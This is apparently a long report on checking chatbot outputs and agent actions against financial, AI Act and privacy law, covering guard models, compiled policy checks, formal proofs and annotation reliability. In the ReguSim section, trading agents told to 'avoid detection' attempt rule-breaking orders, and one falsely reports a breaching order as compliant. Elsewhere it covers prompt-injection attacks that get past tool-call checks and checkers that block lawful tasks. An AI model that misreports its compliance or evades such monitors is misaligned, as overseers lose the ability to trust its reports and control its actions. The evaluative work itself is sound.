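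SCOPE reduces each judgement to a label, even when the model is barely more confident in one answer than in the other. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the uncertainty. For each factual question, they look at the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word, *q*ₜ and *q*ᶠ, and calculate

> *p* = *q*ₜ / (*q*ₜ + *q*ᶠ)

If the model gives "True" a probability of 60 percent and "False" 20 percent, *p* is 0.75. ProbLog, a logic language that works with probabilities, then applies the rules. Suppose a rule treats an exchange as unsafe when both the request and the response are harmful, and the probabilities are 0.75 for the request and 0.8 for the response. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.6. Since this is above the threshold of 0.5, the chatbot has to refuse or rewrite its answer.

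Chatterji and colleagues tested a general safety policy on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. Phi-3, a model from 2024, wrote and checked the answers, and a newer Qwen model scored the results.

| Method | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the chatbot's own prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
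| Separate model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the separate judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each type of error harms the company. PL-Guard has the advantage of letting the company see which rule caused a refusal and adjust the threshold. It took about 30 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, roughly the same as the judge.

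### Checks before an agent acts

An agent changes bookings or makes payments by calling software tools, and a program can inspect each call before it takes effect. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into such checks. It mainly uses the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. These are company rules, such as a ban on modifying basic economy bookings, so the results are not direct evidence about statutes.

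The compiler splits the policy into clauses. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, then turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing every condition from a list that people prepared in advance. It does this five times, and ordinary software discards or repairs unworkable candidates and keeps those that a majority of the attempts produced. The remaining steps use no model. Before each tool call, the finished program looks up facts in the tools' results and the customer's own messages, ignoring the agent's claims. It then allows or blocks the call within microseconds. If it blocks the call, it returns the responsible clause to the agent so that the agent can try something else.

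The software that repairs the rules was essential. The model turned a clause about authenticating customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that point. Yu and colleagues found such structural faults in 37 percent of the airline candidates and 13 percent of the retail ones. When they turned off all the repairs in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

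With the checks in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke the rules fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retail agent. The starting figures depend on whether a single "yes" from the customer is interpreted as covering several changes. If it is, they were 36.8 percent for the airline agent and 13.6 percent for the retail agent, and the retail figure with checks was 5.3 percent. All these figures cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded by hand to measure violations.

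Yu and colleagues also compared the compiled airline rules with that hand-written set. Agents completed 47.6 percent of tasks under the 10 compiled rules and 42.8 percent under the 16 hand-written ones, a difference of 4.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 9.6). They completed 32 percent of tasks on all five attempts under the compiled rules and 28 percent under the hand-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction, and Yu and colleagues claim neither that their rules are better nor that the two sets are equivalent. They compared task completion but not compliance, because the hand-written rules defined what counted as a violation and scoring them against themselves would have been circular.

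The compiled and hand-written sets of rules shared at least one mistake. The airline bans modifying basic economy flights but allows customers to move to a better cabin on the same flights. Both versions of the rule blocked these upgrades, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Yu and colleagues found it only by having another model review the refusals against the full policy and then checking the transcripts.

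How much the checks interfere with lawful actions depends heavily on the task. On a different benchmark, for which Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, agents often had to act on names or addresses they found by reading a document. The checks lowered success on that benchmark's ordinary tasks by as much as 76 percentage points.

Covering more of a policy can also mean blocking too much. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, compiled an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of those rules by hand. The compiled version blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent had broken none of the 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to better coverage of the policy. But the compiled version also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried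 to change a record, so on those runs it was almost as restrictive as a ban on all changes. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation first. A live agent might have done both after a first refusal, which recorded runs cannot show.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Compiling a rule into a program makes it possible to prove mathematically how the program will behave in every possible case, which testing cannot do. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for agents in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that their program allows a tool call only if the encoded policy permits it. The policies can refer to earlier events, for example by allowing a refund only if the customer has confirmed it. In tests with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, agents without the program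 made at least 33 calls that the encoded policy forbids, and agents with it made none.

The guarantee has this form:

If the supplied facts are true and every action passes through the check, the check will block every action that the encoded rule forbids.

Such a proof does not establish that the encoded rule is a correct reading of the law. Sankar and colleagues drafted their rules with a model's help and corrected them by hand, and they note that the proofs cannot reveal errors made at that stage. For section 21, a retailer could prove that its checker never releases a message marked as an inducement while the authorisation field is set to "no". The proof would still hold if the rule left out claims management or did not classify "Buy today" as an inducement.

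The proof also does not establish that the facts given to the program are true. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a separate model decided whether the customer had confirmed an action, and an audit found that this model sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. The program then allowed the call, which was consistent with the proof. The same would happen if the retailer lost its authorisation in March and nobody updated the record until May. In a hybrid checker, the supplied facts also include interpretive judgements, such as a model's answer on whether a message is an inducement, and a proof about the logic holds whether or not those judgements are correct.

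LeanGuard's guarantee is also limited to tool calls, because the program doesn't check the text of a reply. In a separate test with hostile instructions, attacks that did harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel cases with the program and 41.0 percent without it. To cover text, a company would have to add a model that classifies each message, and the proof would not guarantee that the model's classifications were correct.

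Finally, an encoded rule can satisfy the proof and still be far too strict. In the test with hostile instructions, the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

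## Measuring the checker against legal experts

A proof can't show that a checker's verdicts match the law, so a company has to compare them with legal experts' verdicts. The Manchester retailer might take 500 of its chatbot's messages, have lawyers mark each one as an inducement to invest or not, and count how often the checker gives the same answer. The checker's score means little if the lawyers' labels are poor.

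### Building the reference labels

**Who counts as an expert.** The best choice is a lawyer who practises in the relevant area, but such lawyers are scarce and expensive. For *AIReg-Bench*, a test of how well models assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found so few willing specialists that they accepted people with more general legal training. Their six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) scored a checker for German hate-speech law mainly against two paid annotators who had no legal training but worked from detailed guidelines. Von Cossel acknowledges that such labels approximate common understanding, which can differ from what courts decide.

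If only one legal expert labels each case, there is no way to tell whether another would agree. Two experts can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, while three always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question. The labeling time adds up quickly, though. Marino and colleagues expected each label to take about 20 minutes, so their 360 labels would take about 120 hours.

The experts should have the same provision and facts as the checker. If the experts know that a retailer lacks authorisation and the checker doesn't, their answers may differ only because the checker needs access to a record. The experts shouldn't see the checker's verdict or each other's answers, because either could influence them.

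People who annotate laws need practice. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students marked features such as duties and exceptions in 200 provisions. The researchers held more than ten training rounds and rewrote the guidelines until the remaining disagreements no longer came from different readings of the guidelines. Students made many more mistakes when they looked for every feature at once, so the researchers assigned each student only a few features.

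In the same project, the students first labelled independently. They then learned which of their labels were disputed, but not what the others had chosen, and could change their answers. After this step, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.61 to 0.79 for the text of exceptions but fell from 0.78 to 0.74 for if-then statements. The students also labelled 20 provisions twice, which let the researchers check each student's consistency.

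Annotators can't always settle disagreements themselves. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) leaves routine disagreements to discussion, refers conceptual ones to the project lead or an expert, and calls for a file of difficult issues. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter settled every disagreement, and the researchers published all the original labels alongside the final ones. This openness is unusual. Every legal data set for machine learning that Braun (2023) reviewed in *I beg to differ* had removed all traces of disagreement.

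Labels are commonly considered reliable at an alpha of 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions at 0.67. *Deciphering disagreement* reports that the publications Braun examined had an average alpha of 0.677 and a maximum of 0.78, so legal labels rarely reach the usual standard for reliability.

### AIReg-Bench

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether their systems comply, and assessors rely heavily on technical documentation. Because companies rarely publish this documentation, Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of such documentation for invented systems. The systems have eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam monitoring. The excerpts cover five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the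 rest towards subtle violations.

Three annotators read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), giving written reasons. They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documentation, with a median of 4 out of 5.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts road hazards. Its data came mostly from affluent central districts. Outlying areas had about 35 percent of the road network but less than 12 percent of the incident reports, and the system underestimated their risk. The provider had adjusted the model and warned users about the problem, but could not fully correct it. The AI Act's requirement that data be sufficiently representative is a standard, not a rule, so the annotators had to judge whether these measures were enough. They gave scores of 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3.

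Across all the excerpts, alpha was 0.651, just below the threshold for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one annotator who tended to score low and another who tended to score high. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid choosing their experts after seeing the results.

The experts disagreed most about risk management for a credit-scoring system, giving it scores of 1, 5 and 5. The reference label is the median, 5, so a model that agreed with the dissenting expert would be off by four points, the largest possible error.

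Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same documents and nearly the same instructions as the humans, but only the humans could consult outside sources. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the size of each error, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The last column of the table gives the result of a separate test, explained below, of whether a model could replace an individual annotator.

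| Model | Weighted kappa | Scored above the median expert | Scored below | Annotators it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 42.5% | 4.2% | 0 of 3 |
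| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0 of 3 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 39.2% | 20.8% | 0 of 3 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0 of 3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' median score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was more than one point away on only seven. A score that is too high can hide a violation, and o3 mini scored above the median on 65 excerpts and below it on two. Prompting GPT-4o to score harshly cut its average excess from 0.46 points to 0.13, but lowered its agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.775 to 0.722.

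Polling several models might not have revealed this leniency. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini both gave higher scores than the experts did on 42.5 percent of excerpts, and their agreement with each other was 0.92, higher than any model's agreement with the experts.

AIReg-Bench tests how well models assess documents, not how well they block outputs. The models read a long description of a system and estimated the probability that it complied with one named article. An output checker usually has a second or two to allow or block a short message, and the user may be trying to evade the checker. A high score on AIReg-Bench is therefore some evidence that a model can apply the Act's standards to a written account, but little evidence about whether the model would catch an unlawful share promotion.

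The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and the labels reflect the Act as it stood in September 2025. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) provides newer evidence on a different task, answering questions about the Act. It reports a challenge whose organisers kept the questions secret from the contestants. The best systems scored around 90 percent, about 30 percentage points more than the worst. Even the weaker systems generally sounded highly professional, so a company can't judge an assistant by how professional its answers sound.

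### Why a model can match the median better than the experts match each other

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the median expert (0.863) is higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.651), but this does not show that the model is the better judge. The two figures come from different formulas, and even with a single formula the comparison would be misleading, because taking a median removes much of the individual experts' error.

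Suppose three lawyers judge whether messages are inducements, and each is right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority verdict is right about 90 percent of the time. A fourth lawyer who is also right 80 percent of the time would agree with that majority in about 74 percent of cases, which is more often than any two of the first three agree with each other.

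Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. If the model does well enough against at least half of the annotators, the researcher can justify using it in place of a human annotator.

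Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 of their items, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed. GPT-4o could not replace any of the three annotators, although its weighted kappa of 0.775 might seem good on its own.

A model can pass the test even if it is slightly worse than the experts, because the test allows for the higher cost of human work. The test also measures how closely a model matches other annotators, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. Shared mistakes are a real possibility with the AI Act because, as Marino and colleagues note, courts had not yet interpreted it.

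The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange with lawyers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, and about 100 items are often enough. Models passed the newer test in about half of the setups tried, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

### How benchmarks lose their hard cases

Researchers often discard items on which annotators disagree. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the cases a checker is most likely to get wrong.

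| Test | Who set the labels | What happened to disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| AIReg-Bench | Three legal annotators per item | Kept, with the median as the label |
| FinGuard-Bench | Three financial experts | 30 of 1,050 discarded after discussion |
| Rulemapping, main test | Two lay annotators | 132 of 1,000 left out |
| BabelSafe | Five language models | Discarded unless four models agreed |

FinGuard-Bench tests whether models can detect breaches of Chinese financial regulation. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, report that their experts initially agreed on 86.9 percent of items. The experts revised 108 labels after discussing them, and the researchers discarded the 30 items still in dispute. Including those items would lower a checker's accuracy by less than three percentage points, even if it got all 30 wrong.

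Including the 132 posts missing from the main Rulemapping test could lower accuracy by as much as 13 points. Precision and recall could change more, because few of the posts were illegal. Von Cossel also used a second set of 102 posts, which a legal expert labelled and which kept the disputed cases. The model that did best on the main test had a precision of 0.86 there, but 0.53 on the second set. Von Cossel suggests the larger share of borderline posts contributed to the drop, but the second set had only nine illegal posts, so missing one would lower recall by 11 points.

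Zhao and colleagues filtered BabelSafe by removing the items that models disagreed on, so the remaining items probably favor models that reason like the five that set the labels.

For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 pairs of court passages and articles of the French Civil Code. Two legal experts judged whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They agreed on only 66.6 percent of pairs (a kappa of 0.33), and a third expert decided the 339 pairs on which they disagreed.

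The best system, which combined four fairly small models, wrongly reported a citation 66 times, including 45 times on disputed pairs. Error rates are a fairer comparison than these counts, because the disputed pairs contained more than half of the cases where the right answer was "no". The system got 14.3 percent of those cases wrong on disputed pairs and 8.4 percent on the rest. If Floro and colleagues had discarded the disputed pairs, their reported false-alarm rate would have been 8.4 percent instead of 11.7 percent. The models also stayed confident on the disputed pairs, so a company could not have relied on low confidence to find them.

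If three experts still disagree about an item after discussion, it may have no right answer, and any label would penalise some defensible verdicts. That is a reasonable argument for discarding such items, but a deployed checker will have to handle similar cases. Researchers can instead keep the disputed items in a separate group and report how often the checker blocks them, allows them or refers them to a person.

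### When violations are rare

Test sets usually contain far more violations than real traffic does. In FinGuard-Bench, 30.9 percent of the responses break a rule, while a retailer's chatbot might break section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in one message out of a thousand. If that chatbot wrote a million messages, 1,000 of them would be unlawful. A checker with 90 percent recall that wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful messages would flag 900 unlawful messages and 9,990 lawful ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged messages would be unlawful.

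| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Checker passes | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged messages, 900 are unlawful, a precision of about 8 percent. With FinGuard-Bench's mix of responses, the same checker would have a precision of about 98 percent.

How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the software blocks them, 1 percent of lawful messages never reach customers, which the retailer may accept. If compliance officers review each flagged message for a minute, they will spend about 180 hours, mostly on lawful messages.

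To raise precision to 50 percent with the same recall, the retailer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09 percent. Showing that it had done so would take around 3,300 lawful messages without a single false alarm, because a checker that makes no false alarms on *n* lawful items could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. FinGuard-Bench has 705 lawful responses, so a checker with no false alarms on them could still have a rate as high as 0.43 percent. At that rate, the retailer's precision would be only about 17 percent.

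Recall is even harder to measure in real traffic. The retailer can have lawyers review the flagged messages, but the 100 missed violations are spread among the 989,110 messages that the checker passed. A random sample of 5,000 of those would probably contain one violation or none. Companies therefore tend to measure recall on violations written for the test, and the accuracy of the result depends on how closely those examples resemble real violations.

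### What a trustworthy evaluation reports

- The annotators' qualifications, how many judged each item, and what information they and the checker had
- How often the annotators agreed before discussing the items, along with their individual labels
- How many items the researchers discarded and why, with separate scores for disputed items
- Precision and recall for violations, with confidence intervals and the number of violations and lawful items tested
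- The expected share of violations in real use, and the precision at that share
- The model version, the prompt, the date of the legal text, and whether anyone adjusted the checker after seeing its results on the test items

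## Checking outputs against financial regulation

A financial company's chatbot must not mislead customers or hide the risks of an investment. It must not give advice that requires a licence the company lacks, or help anyone evade the law. Section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* concerns who may promote an investment. Other rules govern what a promotion contains, and they apply even to fully licensed companies.

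### Rules and standards in one regulation

American brokers follow Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of Rule 2210 consists of standards rather than rules.

| Requirement | Type | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not predict or project performance | Rule, with exceptions | The message, and sometimes the facts behind an exception |
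| Assume returns of at most 10 percent a year when illustrating tax-deferred growth | Rule | The message |
| Get a qualified principal's approval before sending the same text to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | Rule, with exceptions | The number of recipients and the approval record |
| Show the firm's name "prominently" | Rule for the name, standard for "prominently" | The message as the customer sees it |
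| Treat risks and potential benefits in a balanced way | Standard | The message and the investment's risks |
| Omit no material fact if the omission would mislead | Standard | Facts about the investment |
| Give explanations that suit the audience | Standard | Who the reader is |

If a broker's chatbot writes "This fund returned 9 percent last year and will do so again", a checker can identify the breach from the sentence alone, because it predicts future returns. "This fund has served cautious investors well" is harder to check, because whether it is fair and balanced depends on the fund's performance, its risks and who is reading.

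Risk warnings are also hard to automate. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists questions for firms to ask themselves, including whether a message promoting a high-risk security explains the risks. A checker therefore has to identify which securities are high-risk and which risks they carry. Adding the same disclaimer to every answer is not a safe substitute, because Rule 2210 allows information in a footnote only where that placement would not hinder an investor's understanding.

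The clearest ban in the table, on projections, will become less clear on 1 February 2027, when FINRA starts to allow some projections and targeted returns. Under the version FINRA proposed in February 2026, a firm must limit who can receive them, have a reasonable basis for its assumptions and provide specified information. A checker that now blocks every projection would then need information about the recipient and how the firm calculated the number. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) also reports a securities lawyer's warning that the new rules are not identical to those for investment advisers. A company that is both a broker and an adviser may therefore need two versions of the check.

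### How FinGuard learned Chinese financial regulation

General guard models screen for broad harms such as toxic language or illegal activity, but many financial violations exist only because a specific regulation defines them. Dou and colleagues therefore trained a guard model, FinGuard, on material derived from 3,120 documents published by Chinese financial regulators.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, first extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations from each document. Software grouped similar items, and three senior financial experts resolved overlaps and added categories the model had missed. The resulting list has 35 subcategories in 11 categories, including misleading marketing, unlicensed financial activity and obstruction of supervision. FinGuard checks messages against this list, so it can identify the subcategory a message falls under but not the provision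 it breaks.

Qwen then wrote 13,980 questions from users seeking help with a violation. It also wrote three disguised versions of each, for example by using technical jargon or having the user pose as a compliance officer, which brought the total to 55,920. For every question, it wrote a lawful counterpart with similar wording, so "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A model therefore can't succeed merely by spotting suspicious words.

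Dou and colleagues put the questions to a range of models, including four with their safety training removed, and collected about 1.46 million responses. Several Qwen models voted on whether each response broke a rule. The researchers set aside some question-and-answer pairs for FinGuard-Bench, which experts then checked, and drew the training data from the rest.

FinGuard started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and was trained on 495,590 labelled examples. It was then trained through self-play, in which the same model acted as a writer, producing lawful or unlawful questions, and as a judge, classifying them. The judge was rewarded for matching the intended label. The writer was rewarded most when the judge was right about half the time, which favoured questions of moderate difficulty.

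### How good are the scores?

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives the calculated score for a checker that flags every item without reading it.

| Checker | Questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| FinGuard without self-practice | 84.13 | 84.71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 61.28 | 52.77 |
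| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 16.69 | 22.91 |
| Flag everything | 84.35 | 47.19 |

Flagging every question would score higher than every general model in the table, and higher than FinGuard before it was trained against itself, because 72.9 percent of the questions are requests for help with a violation. FinGuard's 90.23 on questions is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its score on responses is better evidence, since fewer than a third of the responses break a rule and flagging all of them would score 47. On responses, FinGuard leads the best general model by 21 points and its strongest rival, an existing guard model, by 12.

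The same problem affects the comparison between types of violation. FinGuard scored 96.34 on questions about data security and 82.11 on questions about corruption, but 95.5 percent of the data-security questions were violations, so flagging every data-security question would have scored 97.7. Dou and colleagues suggest that procedural rules are easier to apply than rules about intent, which is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

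The general models score lower on responses partly because a smaller share of responses are violations, but responses are also likely to be harder to judge. They average 1,723 tokens, compared with 100 for questions, and the violation may be in one sentence. A response that refuses and then explains part of the forbidden method still counts as a violation. The question is also a poor predictor of whether the response is lawful. In 44.9 percent of the pairs, a user seeks something unlawful and the model gives a lawful reply, and in 2.9 percent an innocent question gets an unlawful reply. A checker that judged each response by its question alone would score 54, slightly more than Gemini-3.1-Flash.

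Responses are also harder to label well than questions. Dou and colleagues limited the self-practice to questions because they had no reliable way to label newly generated responses. The self-practice raised FinGuard's score by 6.1 points on questions and 0.7 points on responses.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on mostly Chinese financial tasks and found a related weakness. The models did well at applied work but lacked a robust understanding of the rules. Neither set of results includes the strongest models of late 2026.

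### What FinGuard gains from a shared source

FinGuard's training and test items come from the same 35 subcategories, question-writing model and responding models. Dou and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions, but they describe splitting the data by question-and-answer pair. The training set may therefore contain a test question with a different model's answer, or a disguised version of that question. The general models received the list of categories but no examples.

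The labels also share a source. The experts were instructed to confirm or correct labels that the pipeline had already assigned. If they left doubtful labels unchanged, this would favour FinGuard, which had learned from labels produced in the same way.

One small experiment helps to estimate the effect. The researchers collected ten policy documents from new sources, and three experts used them to write 100 violating questions, all about consumer rights. FinGuard's F1 was 68.42. The test had no lawful questions and so no possible false alarms, which means FinGuard caught 52 of the 100. It scored 88.76 in the same category of FinGuard-Bench, which requires catching at least 80 percent of violations. The difference is large, but the experts' questions may also have been harder than those written by Qwen.

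After training on the new documents, FinGuard caught 88 of the 100 questions. This is encouraging for a company that wants to add its own policies without labelling examples, but the test doesn't penalise false alarms. A model that had begun to flag more questions of every kind would also have improved, and one that flagged everything would have scored 100.

### Turning exchange rules into programs

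Some financial provisions call for calculation more than judgement. For *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts broke 361 clauses from the Beijing Stock Exchange's rules into 1,159 units. Each unit records who must comply, under what condition, what they must do and any context needed to interpret it. For example, a unit might require a controlling shareholder (subject) who sells shares other than under a court order (condition) to announce the sale 15 days in advance (constraint). The experts also marked links between units, such as when one stops another from applying.

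Two experts agreed closely when labeling a sample of 180 units, with a kappa of 0.866. That is high for legal annotation, but the researchers had excluded extremely ambiguous provisions, and DeepSeek-R1 had suggested candidate units.

The resulting programs check company records, such as share buybacks and dividends, not chatbot answers. The same approach would suit the numerical parts of Rule 2210, such as the 10 percent cap, or checks on an agent that buys back shares for a company.

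Li and colleagues turned the units into 307 programming tasks. The model fills in one or two missing lines in the 215 simple tasks and three lines in the 34 medium tasks, and it writes the whole program in the 58 difficult tasks. The difficulty levels reflect how much code is missing, not how hard the law is. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's first attempt passed every test when the prompt included one worked example.

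| What the model received | Simple | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulation's text | 68.0% | 41.5% | 0.7% |
| The experts' units | 69.4% | 47.4% | 35.1% |
| The units and reasoning steps | 85.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

The experts' units helped most where the model had to write everything. The third row is less informative about a real pipeline, because the data set's reasoning steps explain how to get from the regulation to the program, which is much of the work. Some failures may also have little to do with law. Without a worked example, the model solved none of the difficult tasks even with the experts' units, perhaps because it did not know what form the program should take.

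A company would also need a model to produce the units, and the models tested did this poorly. The best, DeepSeek-V3, correctly located the boundaries of 49 percent of the units. Li and colleagues trace about 45 percent of the failures in their full pipeline to mistakes at this stage.

These models are small or date from early 2025, and current ones would probably write better code. But larger models of the time also made substantive errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, looked for bonus share distributions by tracking changes in a company's total capital, which can change for other reasons.

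### Do trading agents follow the rules in their instructions?

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could avoid a separate checker by stating the law in the agent's prompt. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each managed a simulated account of $100,000 through 30 trading decisions over ten days. The prompt stated the market's rules, such as a ban on trading a share whose price has moved more than 10 percent in a day. Ordinary software checked every order and blocked the forbidden ones, so the experiment measured attempted breaches.

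The researchers varied the agent's goal. In one version, they asked for good returns within the rules. In another, they made profit the only goal and told the agent to "Push every boundary". In a third, they asked for profit while avoiding detection. The table gives the average share of orders that broke a trading rule, leaving out orders that failed only for lack of cash or shares.

| Model | Stay within the rules | Maximise profit | Avoid detection |
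|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.6% | 12.3% | 9.5% |

Breach rates for Astra and Fable were nearly twice as high under the profit goal as under the compliance goal, mostly because sessions without orders count as zero. When told to stay within the rules, Astra placed no orders in half its sessions and Fable in about a third. In sessions with orders, Astra's breach rate was about 14 percent under the compliance goal and 16 percent under the profit goal, and Fable's was about 11 and 14 percent. Prices also moved differently under the two goals, so the instructions may not explain even these gaps.

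More worryingly, the models often broke rules when nothing in their instructions encouraged it. Some orders failed because the prompt left out facts, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. Supplying those facts barely changed the rejection rates of Astra and Fable, although the comparison had too few sessions to be precise. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell the share and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the software blocked the sale.

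Luo and colleagues also had models audit 256 recorded orders, half of which the software had rejected. Given the rules, the account and the order, Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 forbidden orders. When it could also read the trading agent's explanation, it approved 19. Instructing it to check the order against each relevant limit and the explanation against the account cut this to 2. Fable rejected no lawful orders in any version. The explanation had no clear effect on the other models, but Fable's result is a reason to have a checker verify the facts for itself when an agent argues that its action is legal.

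A simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled examples did better than the language models at a different task, spotting manipulative trades. Its F1 was 89.2, and the best language model's was 70.9. As with FinGuard, the training and test examples came from the same generator, so part of that lead may not carry over to real markets.

### Checkers in actual use

American brokers may already use AI to review their communications. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a consultation on changing Rule 2210, accepts such tools as part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. The firm remains responsible for every message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. FINRA is also exploring AI for its own reviews. The notice's discussion of these tools gives no error rates, so it is evidence of demand for checkers but not of their accuracy.

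Regulation also currently limits automation. A qualified principal must approve most retail communications before use, which is difficult when a chatbot writes thousands of them. FINRA has proposed letting firms decide based on risk which communications need that approval. Content standards would stay the same.

The consultation reports that from 2023 to 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications containing their own rankings or comparisons of investment funds. A principal had to approve each one before filing, and FINRA still found 176 of them, about 13 percent, non-compliant. A company deciding how accurate a checker must be should therefore not assume that its current human review is free of errors. Filings like these would also make a better test than synthetic conversations, because firms wrote them for real customers and FINRA decided which ones broke the rule.

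## Checking outputs against privacy and health law

A checker can rarely identify a privacy breach from a single sentence, because whether the sentence is lawful can depend on who receives it. "Anna Reyes has type 2 diabetes" is lawful when a hospital's chatbot writes it to the doctor treating her, and usually unlawful when the same chatbot writes it to her employer. In financial promotions, a single sentence is sometimes enough to identify a breach, such as a promise that a fund will return 9 percent.

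### One diagnosis, five disclosures

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she treats privacy as depending on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting, not on whether it stays secret. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes each flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which is split into purpose and consent.

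HIPAA binds health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally lets them share a patient's information for treatment, payment and running the organisation. For most other purposes they need the patient's written authorisation. In the table, the subject is always Reyes and the information is always her diagnosis.

| Sender | Recipient | Purpose | Authorisation | Under HIPAA |
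|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot | Her doctor | Treatment | None | Permitted |
| Hospital chatbot | Reyes | Answering her request for her records | None | Permitted |
| Hospital chatbot | Her employer | Deciding on a promotion | None | Prohibited |
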